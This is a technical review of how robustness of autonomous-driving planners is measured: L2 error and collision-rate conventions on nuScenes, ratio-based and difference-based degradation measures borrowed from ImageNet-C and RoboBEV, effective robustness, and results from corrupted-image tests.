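# Robustness metrics for autonomous driving planners: trajectory error growth and collision rate under common perturbations

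## Planners, their standard scores, and common perturbations

A driving planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle that decides where the car goes over the next few seconds. Its robustness is how well its plans hold up when something disturbs its inputs, such as fog, a noisy or dead camera, low sun, late data, or a slightly wrong estimate of the car's own position. Researchers usually measure robustness by scoring a planner on clean input and again on disturbed input, then reporting how much its trajectory error and collision rate rise. Both metrics have more than one definition in current use, and the differences between definitions are larger than the effects of many disturbances.

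### From sensor data to a path

Most research planners output a short list of points. *GPT-Driver* (2023), an early attempt to make a language model plan, uses the common format of six waypoints (positions on the ground), half a second apart, covering three seconds. The model receives the positions and predicted movements of nearby road users, the car's path over the last two seconds and a coarse instruction such as "turn right". It also receives the ego status, which is the speed, acceleration and turning rate of the ego vehicle (the car that the planner drives). In one example, the car is moving at 1.46 m/s towards a right turn, with an adult and an animal about seven metres ahead. The last waypoint in the target output is 5.5 m to the right and 5.6 m forward.

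This planner receives a list of objects that other software has extracted from the camera images, rather than the images themselves. This is the traditional arrangement. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a division into perception (what is around the car), prediction (where those things will move) and planning. Each module passes the next a result that engineers can read, so if the car heads for a pedestrian, they can check whether the pedestrian was on the list.

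An end-to-end network is a single trained model that turns camera images into a planned path. UniAD and VAD, two widely copied designs from 2023, still contain parts that detect objects and forecast motion, but these parts pass on learned numerical features rather than a finished list of objects. BEV-Planner, introduced in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), drops the detection and forecasting tasks and learns only from recorded paths. In a chain of separate modules, fog tends to show up as missing or misplaced objects. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how an end-to-end network instead carries the degraded features straight through to the plan, and there may be no readable intermediate mistake.

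### L2 error and its two conventions

A recorded human drive serves as the answer key. The L2 error at step $t$ is the distance in metres between the planned position $(x_t, y_t)$ and the position $(\hat{x}_t, \hat{y}_t)$ that the human driver reached:

$$e_t = \sqrt{(x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2 + (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all points of the path:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} e_t$$

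A low value means the plan resembles what one driver did on one occasion. A plan that takes a different but equally safe path around a parked van scores badly.

Take a plan with errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 m at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and suppose that the error grows evenly in between, so that the half-second points have errors of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.8 m. Its ADE is 0.51 m. Papers that use nuScenes, the standard set of recorded drives, mostly report something else: a figure for each horizon $h$ of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and then the mean of those three figures. Under the endpoint convention, the figure for a horizon is the error at that moment. Under the averaged convention, it is the mean of all errors up to that moment:

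$$L2_{\text{end}}(h) = e_{2h} \qquad\qquad L2_{\text{avg}}(h) = \frac{1}{2h}\sum_{t=1}^{2h} e_t$$

| The example plan | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint convention | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 1.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Averaged convention | 0.15 m | 0.29 m | 0.51 m | 0.32 m |

The same plan can therefore have an "average L2" of 0.60 m or 0.32 m, depending on the convention. *MOVER* (2026), which presents a recent end-to-end planner, gives the weights behind the averaged score. The half-second point enters all three of the averaged figures and the 3-second point enters only the last, so the six steps have weights of 11/36, 11/36, 5/36, 5/36, 2/36 and 2/36. The first second of the plan accounts for 61% of the score and the last second for 11%. The endpoint convention weights the points at 1, 2 and 3 seconds equally and ignores the rest. If fog adds 0.36 m to the error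 at 3 seconds and changes nothing before it, the endpoint score rises by 0.12 m and the averaged score by 0.02 m.

UniAD uses the endpoint convention; VAD and the older ST-P3 (2022) use the averaged one. Papers call the endpoint convention "UniAD metrics" or, following *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), "NoAvg". They call the averaged one "ST-P3 metrics", "VAD-style" or "TemAvg". The label ADE is also ambiguous, since *DriveLM* (2023) uses it for the mean of the three endpoint errors, which is 0.60 m for the example plan, not 0.51 m. Judging by the results in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of language-model planners, recent ones tend to use the averaged convention, though *DriveWLA* (2026) keeps UniAD's definitions.

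Several models have both averaged and endpoint scores. The figures below come from the compilation in *MOVER*, from *GPT-Driver* and from *ExploreVLA* (2026). *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (Yang, 2026) also reports both scores for UniAD.

| Model | L2, averaged | L2, endpoint | Collisions, averaged | Collisions, endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 2.11 m | 3.28 m | 0.71% | 1.51% |
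| UniAD | 0.69 m | 1.03 m | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| GenAD | 0.52 m | 0.91 m | 0.19% | 0.43% |
| PARA-Drive | 0.48 m | 0.83 m | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| GPT-Driver | 0.44 m | 0.84 m | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| ExploreVLA | 0.44 m | 0.77 m | 0.10% | – |
| MOVER | 0.28 m | 0.55 m | 0.04% | 0.12% |

No fixed factor converts one column into the other, because the ratio depends on how steeply a model's error grows towards the end of the plan. The endpoint error is 1.5 times the averaged error for UniAD and 1.9 times for GPT-Driver. The ranking of planners can also change between conventions. PARA-Drive has twice UniAD's collision rate under the averaged convention but a slightly lower one at the endpoints.

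Mislabelled scores are common enough to be worth checking for. *MindDriver* (2026) lists a VAD variant at 0.37 m under "ST-P3 metrics" and a UniAD variant at 0.46 m under "UniAD metrics". Both rows match the same table by Li and colleagues, who scored every model with the same metric implementation, so at least one label must be wrong.

### Checking a plan for collisions

To test a plan for collisions, the evaluation code places a box the size of the ego vehicle on each waypoint and looks for overlap with the labelled boxes of other road users at that moment. Let $c_{b,t}$ be 1 if the plan for frame $b$ overlaps something at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ frames the endpoint collision rate in per cent is

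$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{end}}(h) = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} c_{b,2h}$$

and the averaged version takes the mean over all steps up to $h$, as with L2 error. *MOVER* gives the raw counts behind one such rate: 1, 3 and 14 overlaps at 1, 2 and 3 seconds in 5,119 frames, hence $100 \times 18 / (3 \times 5{,}119) = 0.117\%$.

Neither version quite measures how often a plan hits something. If a plan clips a car at 2.5 seconds and is clear at every other waypoint, it counts as no collision under the endpoint convention and as a sixth of a collision at the 3-second horizon under the averaged convention. Li and colleagues object that this treats the steps as independent events, and they count a plan as a collision if it overlaps an object at any step up to the horizon.

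They also list other defects. The other road users replay their recorded tracks and cannot react to the plan. If the planner brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may hit the ego vehicle in the evaluation, although a real driver would have slowed down. Common implementations also hold the ego vehicle's heading fixed for the whole three seconds. In a turn, the vehicle's box then points the wrong way, so the check misses real overlaps and reports false ones. Li and colleagues estimate the heading from the path instead. They also use 0.1 m grid cells instead of the usual 0.5 m, because coarse cells can register contact between vehicles that never touch, as Zhai and colleagues had pointed out.

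The collision checks also differ in which road users they include. *ActiveAD* (Lu et al., 2024) found that UniAD's check includes only vehicles, while those of ST-P3 and VAD add pedestrians. Together, such choices affect the scores considerably. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports that UniAD's planner has an L2 error of 0.947 m and a collision rate of 0.28% on UniAD's own metrics. On those of Li and colleagues, its L2 error falls to 0.648 m and its collision rate nearly doubles, to 0.53%.

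A planner can also have a low collision rate even if its plans leave the road, because the collision check ignores kerbs. UniAD's final step shifts the planned path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that turning this step on lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of plans that crossed a road boundary from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### The nuScenes recordings

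nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. The recording car carried six cameras that cover the full circle and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Human-checked labels for surrounding objects exist at two frames per second. The official split, as *GenAD* (2024) gives it, is 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Planner papers report on the 150 validation scenes, which amount to 50 minutes of driving and 6,019 labelled frames.

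The last six of these frames in each scene have no complete three-second future to compare with. Removing them leaves 5,119 frames, the number Li and colleagues and *MOVER* use. *FactorDrive* (2026) also drops the first three frames of each scene, which lack enough history, leaving 4,669. ST-P3's original code kept the last six frames and mistakenly took their future positions from other scenes, so its much-quoted scores are based partly on incorrect ground truth.

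The driving is mostly easy. The instruction is to go straight in 4,436 of the 5,119 frames (87%). Bad conditions are also rare. Lu and colleagues count 13 rainy night scenes among the 700 training scenes.

### Open loop and closed loop

All the scores so far come from open-loop evaluation. The planner proposes a path, the code scores it, and the next frame begins from wherever the human driver went, whatever the planner proposed. If the planner drifts towards the kerb, the next frame puts it back in the middle of the lane half a second later, so its errors cannot accumulate.

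In closed-loop evaluation, the planner steers the vehicle. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, requires the planner to keep interacting with other traffic and update its decisions as the scene changes, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). It has 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around a safety-critical situation. Its main metric is the Driving Score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Bench2Drive also has an open-loop L2 error, but according to *iPad* (2025) this is averaged over two seconds rather than three, so it is not directly comparable with nuScenes results.

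Recorded drives contain real camera images and real traffic, while simulated images and drivers differ from real ones in ways that are hard to quantify. How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving seems to depend on the difficulty of the scenes. On nuScenes, Zhai and colleagues' AD-MLP, a small network that receives no images, matched camera-based planners. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulator benchmark with more varied driving, the same design had the highest L2 error of the models tested and the worst closed-loop result, succeeding on 1% of routes. These results give some support for open-loop testing on hard scenes, but little for relying on it on easy ones.

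### Common perturbations

A common perturbation is a disturbance that occurs in ordinary use. One way to study its effect is to sort existing recordings by condition. Lu and colleagues did this with a small version of VAD and found that the average L2 error rose from 0.67 m by day to 1.01 m at night, while the collision rate fell from 0.27% to 0.14%. But the night scenes show different roads and traffic, so darkness may not have caused either change.

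Artificial corruption avoids this problem by altering only the images of a scene, so the planner faces the same situation with clean and corrupted images. Li and colleagues added snow, fog, glare and rain to the camera images, and also replaced them with blank ones. Fang and colleagues studied fog, brightness changes and random noise.

| Perturbation | How a test imitates it | What sets its strength |
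|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Add a random number to every pixel | Spread of the random numbers |
| Blur | Mix each pixel with its neighbours, along a line for motion blur | Width of the mix |
| Fog | Blend the image towards pale grey, ideally more at greater distance | Density |
| Rain, snow | Draw streaks or flakes and reduce contrast | Number and size |
| Lighting | Brighten, darken or add glare | Size of the change |
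| Camera loss | Blank one or more images | Cameras or frames lost |
| Position or heading error | Shift or rotate the car's estimate of where it is | Metres or degrees |
| Delay | Supply an older frame | Milliseconds |

The perturbations in the last two rows don't alter the images, but they can still do harm. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts the car 2.8 m ahead of the position its data show. A heading error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 30 m ahead by half a metre.

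Many test suites offer each perturbation at preset severity levels, often numbered 1 to 5. These levels rank strength only within one type of perturbation. Level 3 fog and level 3 noise are not measured in the same physical unit, and the density of level 3 fog may differ between programs. An average over types and levels therefore depends on which ones the suite's designers chose to include.

L2 error can penalize a planner for responding sensibly to artificial weather, because the human driver and everyone else in the recording were driving in clear air. A planner that drives 1 m/s slower than the recorded car in added fog is 3 m behind it after three seconds, and the full 3 m counts as error.

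Unlike common perturbations, adversarial perturbations come from a deliberate search for changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a given model fail. Tests with them probe the worst case an attacker could construct, while tests with common perturbations estimate how much a planner's performance drops because of weather and unintended faults.

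## Formulas that turn clean and perturbed scores into a robustness figure

Researchers combine a planner's clean and perturbed scores using several formulas, which can rank the same planners in opposite orders. In the formulas below, $c$ is the clean score, $p$ is the perturbed score on the same scenes, and $d = p - c$ is the difference. Both scores are L2 errors or collision rates, so lower is better.

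### Six measures

For example, Fang and colleagues ran UniAD on nuScenes with Gaussian noise at severity level 5. Its average L2 error rose from 0.94 to 1.38 m and its collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%. With a repair method that adjusts a few of the network's parameters as frames come in, the L2 error under the same noise fell to 1.25 m. In the table, $r$ is this score after repair.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Question | UniAD's L2 error |
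|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed score | $p$ | m or % | How large is the error under the disturbance? | 1.38 m |
| Absolute increase | $d = p - c$ | m or percentage points | How much error does the disturbance add? | 0.44 m |
| Relative growth | $100\,d/c$ | % | How large is the added error next to the planner's ordinary error? | 47% |
| Plan deviation | $D$, below | m | How far does the disturbance move the plan? | – |
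| Slope | change in $p$ per unit of strength | m per unit | How much does a stronger disturbance cost? | – |
| Recovery rate | $100\,(p-r)/(p-c)$ | % | What share of the added error does a repair remove? | 29.5% |

The perturbed score probably matters most to a passenger in fog, who is exposed to the total error and not just the part the fog added. But it doesn't show the cause of that error. A planner with 1.4 m of error in fog may be a good one that gets much worse in fog or a mediocre one that fog barely affects, and an engineer would fix these differently.

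Absolute increase and relative growth are both meant to separate the effect of the disturbance from the planner's ordinary error. They are easy to confuse for collision rates, because both are written with a per cent sign. For example, UniAD's collision rate rose by 0.66 percentage points, which is a relative growth of 228%.

**Plan deviation** leaves out the recorded human drive. If $a_t$ is the position that the planner chooses for step $t$ from clean input, and $b_t$ the one it chooses from perturbed input, then

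$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert b_t - a_t \rVert$$

By the triangle inequality, a scene's ADE can rise by at most $D$, and it can rise by much less. If noise moves a plan from half a metre left of the human's path to half a metre right of it, $D$ is 1 m but the ADE does not change.

Definitions of plan deviation vary. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that outputs a 64-waypoint path and a written explanation. They define deviation as the Euclidean norm of the difference between the entire clean and perturbed paths, without dividing by the number of waypoints. Read literally, their formula turns a 1 m shift at every waypoint into a deviation of $\sqrt{64} = 8$ m. They also count the scenes where deviation exceeds 5 m, which would correspond to a shift of about 0.6 m at every waypoint.

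Calculating **the slope** requires tests at several perturbation strengths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used four levels of Gaussian noise with spread $\sigma$. The clean ADE was 2.00 m.

| Noise $\sigma$ | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 2.01 m | 2.07 m | 2.16 m | 2.30 m |

A straight line through these four points has a slope of 0.0048 m per unit of $\sigma$, or about 0.05 m for every 10 units. The paper offers this to developers as a formula for assessing risk, while acknowledging that four points are few for fitting a line. The points curve upwards, with a slope of 0.003 between the first two levels and 0.007 between the last two. At zero noise, the line gives 1.94 m, which is better than the clean score. The single slope therefore describes the tested range tolerably well, but extrapolating from it would be unwise.

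A slope also needs to be computed over a physical scale, because a slope over numbered severity levels depends on how far apart the test suite's designers happened to set those levels.

**The recovery rate** describes a repair method rather than a planner, and it becomes unstable when noise adds little error. Fang and colleagues report a mean L2 recovery of 36.4% over six planners. The error of one planner, CoIRL-AD, rose from 0.63 m to 0.65 m under noise and returned to 0.63 m after repair, so its recovery of 94.8% removed only 0.02 m of error. For the much older ST-P3, a recovery of 34.3% removed 0.69 m. Without CoIRL-AD the mean is 24.7%, and the median of all six is 28%. A planner that noise does not harm has no meaningful recovery rate, so the mean has to leave it out. The rate can also be negative. One stripped-down variant of the repair method raised UniAD's collision rate under noise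 from 0.95% to 0.99%, a recovery of −6.3%.

### ImageNet-C: dividing by a reference model

Most of these measures are based on earlier ones from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption at five severity levels to the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard object recognition dataset. They called the result ImageNet-C and measured how often a classifier's top answer was wrong.

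Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they did not simply average the error rates. They divided a model's errors on each corruption type $k$ by those of a fixed reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. With $E_{k,s}$ for the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error in per cent is

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{k,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{k,s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

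The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruption types. A value of 80 means the model makes about a fifth fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet. The formula doesn't use the model's clean score, so the mCE is the perturbed score with different weights for different corruptions. AlexNet is wrong on 56.5% of brightened images and 92.3% of images with impulse noise (randomly coloured pixels), so an improvement of one percentage point on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise.

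*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the same formula and the same reason for it. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, any reference model will do. This is true for a single corruption, because dividing every model's error by the same number cannot change their order, but the choice of reference can change the order of the averages. For example, say planner X has errors of 0.6 m in fog and 1.4 m in noise, and planner Y has 0.8 m and 1.2 m. Against a reference planner with errors of 0.8 m and 1.6 m, X scores 81 and Y scores 88, so X is ahead (lower is better). Against a reference planner with 1.6 m and 1.2 m, X scores 77 and Y scores 75, so Y is ahead.

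Hendrycks and Dietterich noticed that a classifier could have a good mCE merely because it is accurate in general. They added a second formula that compares increases:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_k = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{k,s} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{k,s}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The word "relative" in the name is slightly misleading, because the formula divides the model's absolute increase in error by AlexNet's absolute increase, not by the model's own clean error.

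The two formulas gave different measures of the field's progress. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE of 76.7 is a clear improvement, but its relative mCE of 105.0 means that corruption adds slightly more error to it than to AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images. The two measures agree on ResNeXt-50, which improves on ResNet-50 in clean error (22.9%), mCE (68.2) and relative mCE (88.6).

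The same paper defines a counterpart to plan deviation, called "flip probability". It uses a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, in which each photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The flip probability is how often the classifier's top answer changes between neighbouring frames, whether or not either answer is right. When the photograph slowly changes in size, a smaller ResNet changes its answer 15.6% of the time. Stability differs from resistance to corruption, since some VGG networks were as stable as ResNets even though the VGG networks made more mistakes on corrupted images.

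### RoboBEV: dividing by the model's own clean score

The step from photographs to driving came with Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *RoboBEV*. They tested 26 models that detect vehicles and other objects from nuScenes camera images, under eight corruptions at three severity levels. This is a test of perception, with no planning involved. The score is the nuScenes Detection Score $N$, for which higher is better. They kept the mCE, computed from $1 - N$ with a detector named DETR3D as the reference, and added a resilience rate:

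$$\mathrm{RR}_k = 100 \cdot \frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3} N_{k,s}}{N_{\text{clean}}}$$

The resilience rate is the share of its clean score that a model keeps under a corruption. The mean over the eight corruptions is the mean resilience rate (mRR). Multiplying mRR by the clean score gives the average score under corruption, so models with different clean scores can rank differently on the two measures.

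| Detector | Clean score | mCE (lower is better) | mRR (higher is better) | Average score under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 100.00 | 70.8% | 0.299 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 100.01 | 55.0% | 0.299 |
| BEVFormer-S (small) | 0.262 | 114.43 | 76.9% | 0.202 |

DETR3D and Sparse4D perform equally well on corrupted images. Sparse4D has the lower resilience rate only because it performs much better on clean images, so it is the better choice on these numbers. The small single-frame version of BEVFormer has the highest resilience rate of the detectors compared, at 77%, but its score on clean images is very low.

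A low resilience rate may still be informative. Xie and colleagues suspect that some detectors with high clean scores have adapted too closely to nuScenes and lose part of their advantage when the images change. An engineer trying to improve Sparse4D would want to know that corruption lowers its score by 45%. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), the extended study, reports both measures again. The mCE improves roughly linearly as the clean score rises, while the resilience rate shows no such trend.

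Dividing by a model's own clean score can also rank models differently depending on whether the score counts successes or failures. On the brightened images of ImageNet-C, AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to 56.5%, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 32%. Error grows by 30% for AlexNet and 34% for ResNet-50, so AlexNet looks more robust. If the same results are expressed as accuracy, AlexNet falls from 56.5% to 43.5% and keeps 77% of its clean score, while ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to about 68% and keeps 89%, so ResNet-50 looks more robust.

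L2 error and collision rate measure failure, while the Driving Score used in simulators measures success, so a "20% degradation" in one kind of metric is not comparable with a "20% degradation" in the other. The mismatch is largest when failures are rare. If a planner's collision rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, it doubles, but the share of collision-free plans falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

### When relative growth reverses a ranking

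Take two planners, A and B, with clean errors $c_A$ and $c_B$ and increases $d_A$ and $d_B$. Suppose the disturbance adds less error to A, so $d_A < d_B$. A nevertheless has the larger relative growth if

$$\frac{d_A}{c_A} > \frac{d_B}{c_B} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{d_A}{d_B} > \frac{c_A}{c_B}$$

Because $d_A/d_B$ is below 1, this can only happen if $c_A/c_B$ is also below 1, which means A has the lower clean error. A's error also increases less under perturbation, so its perturbed error is lower too. So whenever relative growth reverses the order given by absolute increase, the planner with the higher relative growth has the lower clean error, the lower perturbed error and the smaller absolute increase.

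For example, suppose A's error rises from 0.5 to 0.8 m and B's from 1.0 to 1.4 m. The condition holds, since $d_A/d_B = 0.75$ and $c_A/c_B = 0.5$. A's error grows by 60% and B's by 40%, but A is still the better choice both with and without the perturbation because its error is lower.

If B and the clean error of A stay fixed, the verdict depends on how much error the disturbance adds to A:

| Error added to A | Better by relative growth | Better by absolute increase | Better by perturbed score |
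|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.2 m | A | A | A |
| 0.2 to 0.4 m | B | A | A |
| 0.4 to 0.9 m | B | B | A |
| More than 0.9 m | B | B | B |

So relative growth turns against the more accurate planner long before that planner becomes the worse one to use in fog.

Reversals occur in real ImageNet-C results. With ResNet-50 as A and AlexNet as B, the relative corruption error is $d_A/d_B$ in per cent, and $c_A/c_B$ is 23.9/43.5, or 55%. A relative corruption error between 55 and 100 is a reversal, because ResNet-50 then has the smaller absolute increase but the larger relative growth. The tables of Hendrycks and Dietterich contain five: brightness (62), fog (79), contrast (89), defocus blur (97) and frost (97). On the other ten corruptions the value is above 100, so ResNet-50 also has the larger absolute increase. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 beats AlexNet 15 times by perturbed score, 5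 times by absolute increase and never by relative growth.

The same effect can occur with planners, as in the collision rates of DistillDrive and UniAD in the noise test by Fang and colleagues. It also matters for MCL2 and MCC, the ratio-based scores in a benchmark for language-model planners.

### What ratios and differences assume

Each measure is fair under some assumption about how a disturbance affects planners of different accuracy, so it doesn't follow that everyone should report absolute increases.

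If fog multiplied every planner's error by 1.4, relative growth would be 40% for all of them, correctly rating them as equally robust. The absolute increase would be 0.2 m for a planner with 0.5 m of clean error and 0.4 m for one with 1.0 m, making the less accurate planner look more fragile. If fog instead added 0.3 m to every planner's error, the absolute increase would be the fair measure, because relative growth would be 60% for the first planner and 30% for the second.

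A ratio of error rates describes the effect of some corruptions well, while a difference suits others. On ImageNet-C, brightening adds 13 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 8 to ResNet-50's, but the relative growth is similar (30% and 34%), so a ratio describes the result well. Gaussian noise adds almost the same amount to each (45 and 47 points), while the relative growth is 104% for AlexNet and nearly 200% for ResNet-50, so a difference describes that result well. Error rates also cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier that is wrong 60% of the time cannot double its error rate.

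For collision rates there is a simple argument in favour of differences. Suppose fog causes a collision in a share $q$ of the plans that would otherwise have been clear. The perturbed rate is then

$$p = c + q\,(1 - c)$$

Clean collision rates on nuScenes are mostly below 1%, so this is practically $c + q$, and the absolute increase gives $q$ directly. Relative growth is about $q/c$, which becomes very large as $c$ approaches zero. It is also affected by the statistical uncertainty of the clean rate, which may be based on only a few collisions. The argument fails if fog mainly makes already risky scenes riskier, and a ratio could then describe the effect better.

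Position errors are more complicated, because they have a direction as well as a size. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the clean error at a waypoint and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the shift that a disturbance causes. The squared length of the new error is

$$\lVert \mathbf{e} + \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert^2 + \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbf{e}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

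If the shift has nothing to do with the clean error, it points back towards the human's path about as often as away from it, and the last term averages out to zero. The errors then combine as root mean squares, with $s$ for the typical size of the shift:

$$p = \sqrt{c^2 + s^2}$$

Now apply the same shift of 0.5 m to two planners:

| Clean error | Perturbed error | Absolute increase | Relative growth |
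|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 0.64 m | 0.24 m | 60% |
| 1.00 m | 1.12 m | 0.12 m | 12% |

The disturbance moves both plans equally far, but both measures make the more accurate planner look more fragile. For a small shift $s$ and clean error $c$, the error increases by roughly $s^2/2c$. Halving a planner's clean error therefore doubles its absolute increase and quadruples its relative growth, even though the planner reacts no more strongly to the disturbance.

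When this model holds, $\sqrt{p^2 - c^2}$ equals the size of the shift. It gives 0.5 m for both planners in the table. For planners A and B from the previous example, it gives 0.62 m and 0.98 m, so A is steadier by this measure. The formula is only approximate for published L2 scores, because they are mean distances rather than root mean squares.

The noise results for Alpamayo R1 roughly fit this formula. If $c$ is the clean ADE of 2.00 m and $s$ grows in proportion to the noise, scaled so that the strongest noise gives the measured 2.30 m, the formula gives 2.01, 2.06 and 2.16 m for the three weaker levels. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured 2.01, 2.07 and 2.16 m, while their straight line gives 1.99, 2.09 and 2.18 m. With one model and four data points, this is only a hint that an accurate planner may show a larger increase than an inaccurate one merely because it is accurate.

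### Effective robustness

Looking at how a large number of ordinary models behave avoids having to choose between ratios, differences and root mean squares in advance. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) did this with 204 ImageNet classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

They start from a pair of models. One has an accuracy of 80% on the standard test and 75% on a harder one, and the other has 90% and 76%. The second model is better on both tests but loses 14 points instead of 5. Part of that loss may be normal for a model that starts at 90%. To find out what is normal, Taori and colleagues took the 78 classifiers in their collection that had standard training and no special robustness method. They plotted each one's accuracy on the harder test against its accuracy on the standard test and fitted a line, $\beta$. Effective robustness is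 the distance of a model $f$ from that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

A model with $\rho = 0$ does as well on the harder test as the fitted line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. The fit uses logit-transformed accuracies, $\ln\big(a/(1-a)\big)$ for an accuracy $a$, because this transform stretches the scale near 0 and 100% and gave the straightest lines. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test set, the fit had an $r^2$ of 1.00 to two decimals. Most robustness methods left models close to the line. The main exceptions were some models with far more training data, which gained only about 1 to 2 percentage points on ImageNetV2.

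A high $\rho$ does not by itself make a model worth using. Adversarial training gave classifiers an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of consistency across video frames, but the ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version. They had lost so much standard accuracy that the line predicted an even lower score. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with a robustness method and the same model without it, and they ask for both this difference and $\rho$ to be positive. They call the difference "relative robustness". Xie and colleagues use that term for the mCE, and Hendrycks and Dietterich use it for the relative mCE, so it is best to check the formula whenever the phrase appears.

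For planners, where lower scores are better, the sign turns round:

$$\rho = \beta(c) - p$$

Suppose ordinary planners with a clean error of 0.5 m typically reach 0.85 m in a given fog test, and those with 1.0 m reach 1.3 m. Planner A, at 0.8 m, would then be 0.05 m better than expected, and planner B, at 1.4 m, would be 0.1 m worse. This ranking agrees with the absolute increases and contradicts the relative growth, but a different $\beta$ could have reversed it.

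The difficulty is in obtaining $\beta$. It requires:

- Many planners without special robustness training, spread over a wide range of clean errors. Taori and colleagues had 78 standard classifiers. The noise test by Fang and colleagues has six planners.
- One scoring convention and one set of frames for all of them. In that noise test, SparseDrive has a clean L2 error of 1.13 m under the endpoint convention. Its error in severe fog, from another table in the same paper, is 0.63 m. Fog does not halve a planner's error, so the two figures cannot belong on the same graph.
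- A separate line for each perturbation and each severity level, since fog and noise may follow different trends.
- A suitable scale. The logit transform works for accuracy, which lies between 0 and 100%. L2 error has no upper limit, so a logarithm is the more natural candidate, though someone would have to check that it gives a straight line. Collision rates could use the logit, except that a planner with no collisions at all would sit at minus infinity.
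- Planners with comparable inputs. Taori and colleagues warn that the trend may depend on more than standard accuracy, for instance on a model's architecture. AD-MLP, which receives no images, is an extreme case. Fog in the images cannot change its plan, so its increase is exactly zero, and on a graph of camera-based planners it would look extraordinarily robust.

Even a well-fitted line would apply only to the disturbance used to fit it. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.24 between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of unaltered photographs, among classifiers that used a robustness method or extra training data. Single corruptions such as brightness were somewhat better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but none reliably predicted robustness to every natural change they tested. A planner that stays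 above the trend in computer-generated fog would still need to be tested in real fog.

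## Experiments with corrupted camera images on recorded drives

A common way to test a planner's robustness is to corrupt the camera images of nuScenes, run the planner on them and compare its plans with the same human drives used for the original images. In published tests, severe noise, snow and fog consistently raise the collision rate of nearly every planner, and usually its L2 error too. The results are much less consistent on which planner is the most robust, partly because the papers average and divide their scores differently.

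### RobustE2E: an average of weather and attacks

*RobustE2E* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind on two planners, UniAD and ST-P3. It applied 17 types of corruption at five severity levels, grouped into noise, blur, weather, and digital distortions such as JPEG compression. It also included six adversarial attacks, all with full access to the network. The paper's own attack, the Module-Wise Attack, also alters the numerical features that one part of the network passes to the next. Fog or a camera fault would not alter these features in such a targeted way.

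The paper reports that L2 error grew by an average of 58.72% for UniAD and 82.79% for ST-P3, and that collision rates rose by 0.74% and 1.66%, respectively. These averages combine attacks with common corruptions. For each planner, the results tables have six rows of scores for attacks and four for groups of corruptions, so attacks carry 60% of the weight. The mean of all ten rows gives L2 error growth of 58.4% for UniAD and 81.9% for ST-P3. These two figures also appear elsewhere in the paper, so the slightly higher ones are probably mistakes.

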